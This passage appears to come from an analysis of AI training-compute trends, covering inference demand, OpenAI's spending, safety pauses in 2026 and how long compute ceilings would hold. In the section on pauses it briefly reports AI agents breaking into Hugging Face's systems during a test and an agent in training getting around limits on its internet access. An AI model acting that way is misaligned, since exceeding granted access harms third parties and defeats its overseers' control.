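Demand from users could still keep those chips busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens of text a second if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The low end applies when each request includes a very long text for the model to read, as requests often do when AI agents write software.

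The world's capacity to serve users was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens providers processed was growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models. The chips could still have served all the world's existing traffic if requests were short or of medium length. Capacity for agents has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had risen 2.6-fold.

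A shortage would raise the price of tokens, so developers would lose more revenue for each chip they kept for training. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its products, and that it cancelled its video generator, Sora, for this reason. OpenAI then did its largest training run.

OpenAI's spending in 2025 shows other uses of compute crowding out some research and training. Its cloud bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion, while its spending on compute for research and training rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. With speed per dollar improving 1.3-fold, the projected spending would buy 2.3 times as much computing power for research and training as in 2024. If the largest run grew at that rate each year, ceilings at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the frontier would last 2.7, 5.4 and 8.1 years.

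However, one year of data is weak evidence of a trend. An even split of the $50 billion budget for 2026 would give research and training $25 billion, 2.8 times the 2025 figure. Serving users also brings in revenue that pays for training, so more demand can lead to larger training runs once new data centres open.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (14 to 28 August, according to *GPT 6*). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

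In late September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI also paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are short compared with the headroom under any of the ceilings. Two weeks is 0.04 years, or about 2 per cent of the 1.7 years that a ceiling at ten times the frontier provides if training compute grows fourfold a year. Even if the September pause had continued until 1 December, it would have lasted less than ten weeks, or 0.18 years.

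A pause adds at most its own length to the headroom, and it may add less because companies keep building data centres during it. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it would grow about 30 per cent in ten weeks, so a developer could make up for a ten-week pause by using about 30 per cent more chips for its next run.

### What happens if runs stay the same size

If the largest training run stops growing, the growth factor is one and the headroom formula gives a ceiling that lasts forever. In practice, developers' ability to reach the ceiling would keep increasing. The table assumes that the largest run stays at 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP, the rough figure for Astra, while the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year from the present size of Colossus 2. It shows how long a run using the whole site would take to reach ceilings 10 and 100 times the size of that largest run.

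| Years without a larger run | Days to reach 10 times the frontier | Days to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 | 2,220 |
| 1 | 89 | 888 |
| 2 | 36 | 355 |
| 3 | 14 | 142 |

Delays in communication between chips would probably rule out the shortest times. But a developer could still pass the lower ceiling within a few months of deciding to after two years of flat training compute, or the higher ceiling after three. Governments that had relied on the flat trend would have those few months to react.

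Companies already plan hardware on this scale. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that 400,000 GPUs would come online after the 100,000 that trained Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. At 30 per cent utilisation, 400,000 of the same chips would reach 5 x 10^27 FLOP in three months of 8-bit training or six months of 16-bit training. Lee expected that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At that rate, it would reach 5 x 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

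A developer would have to prepare for such a run. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its training software and link several clusters, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*. A developer would also have to test its methods at smaller scales and take chips away from customers or researchers. Inspectors who could see how developers were using their chips would probably notice these steps. Without inspectors, the outside world might learn of the run only when the model came out. Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

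### How to tell a lasting change from a delay

Because of that lag, a few months without a new record are very weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The share of research compute that goes to final runs is a better indicator. If it stays near a tenth while research budgets double or triple each year, record runs will follow. The slowdown would last if the share fell as fast as the budgets grew. Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply the figures.

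While reinforcement learning was a small part of training compute, developers could expand it without making their runs much larger. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, any large increase in it makes the whole run much larger. If leading models kept improving after that point with no growth in training compute, developers would have found some other way to improve them, and runs could stay the same size for years.

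OpenAI's next large run will test more directly whether the pause in growth after GPT-4.5 was a delay or a lasting change. If the company uses most of the 400,000 GPUs for one model, it was only a delay. If it splits them among many smaller models and its customers, a lasting change becomes more likely. Astra makes a delay more likely at OpenAI, but there is no comparable public evidence for Google or Anthropic.
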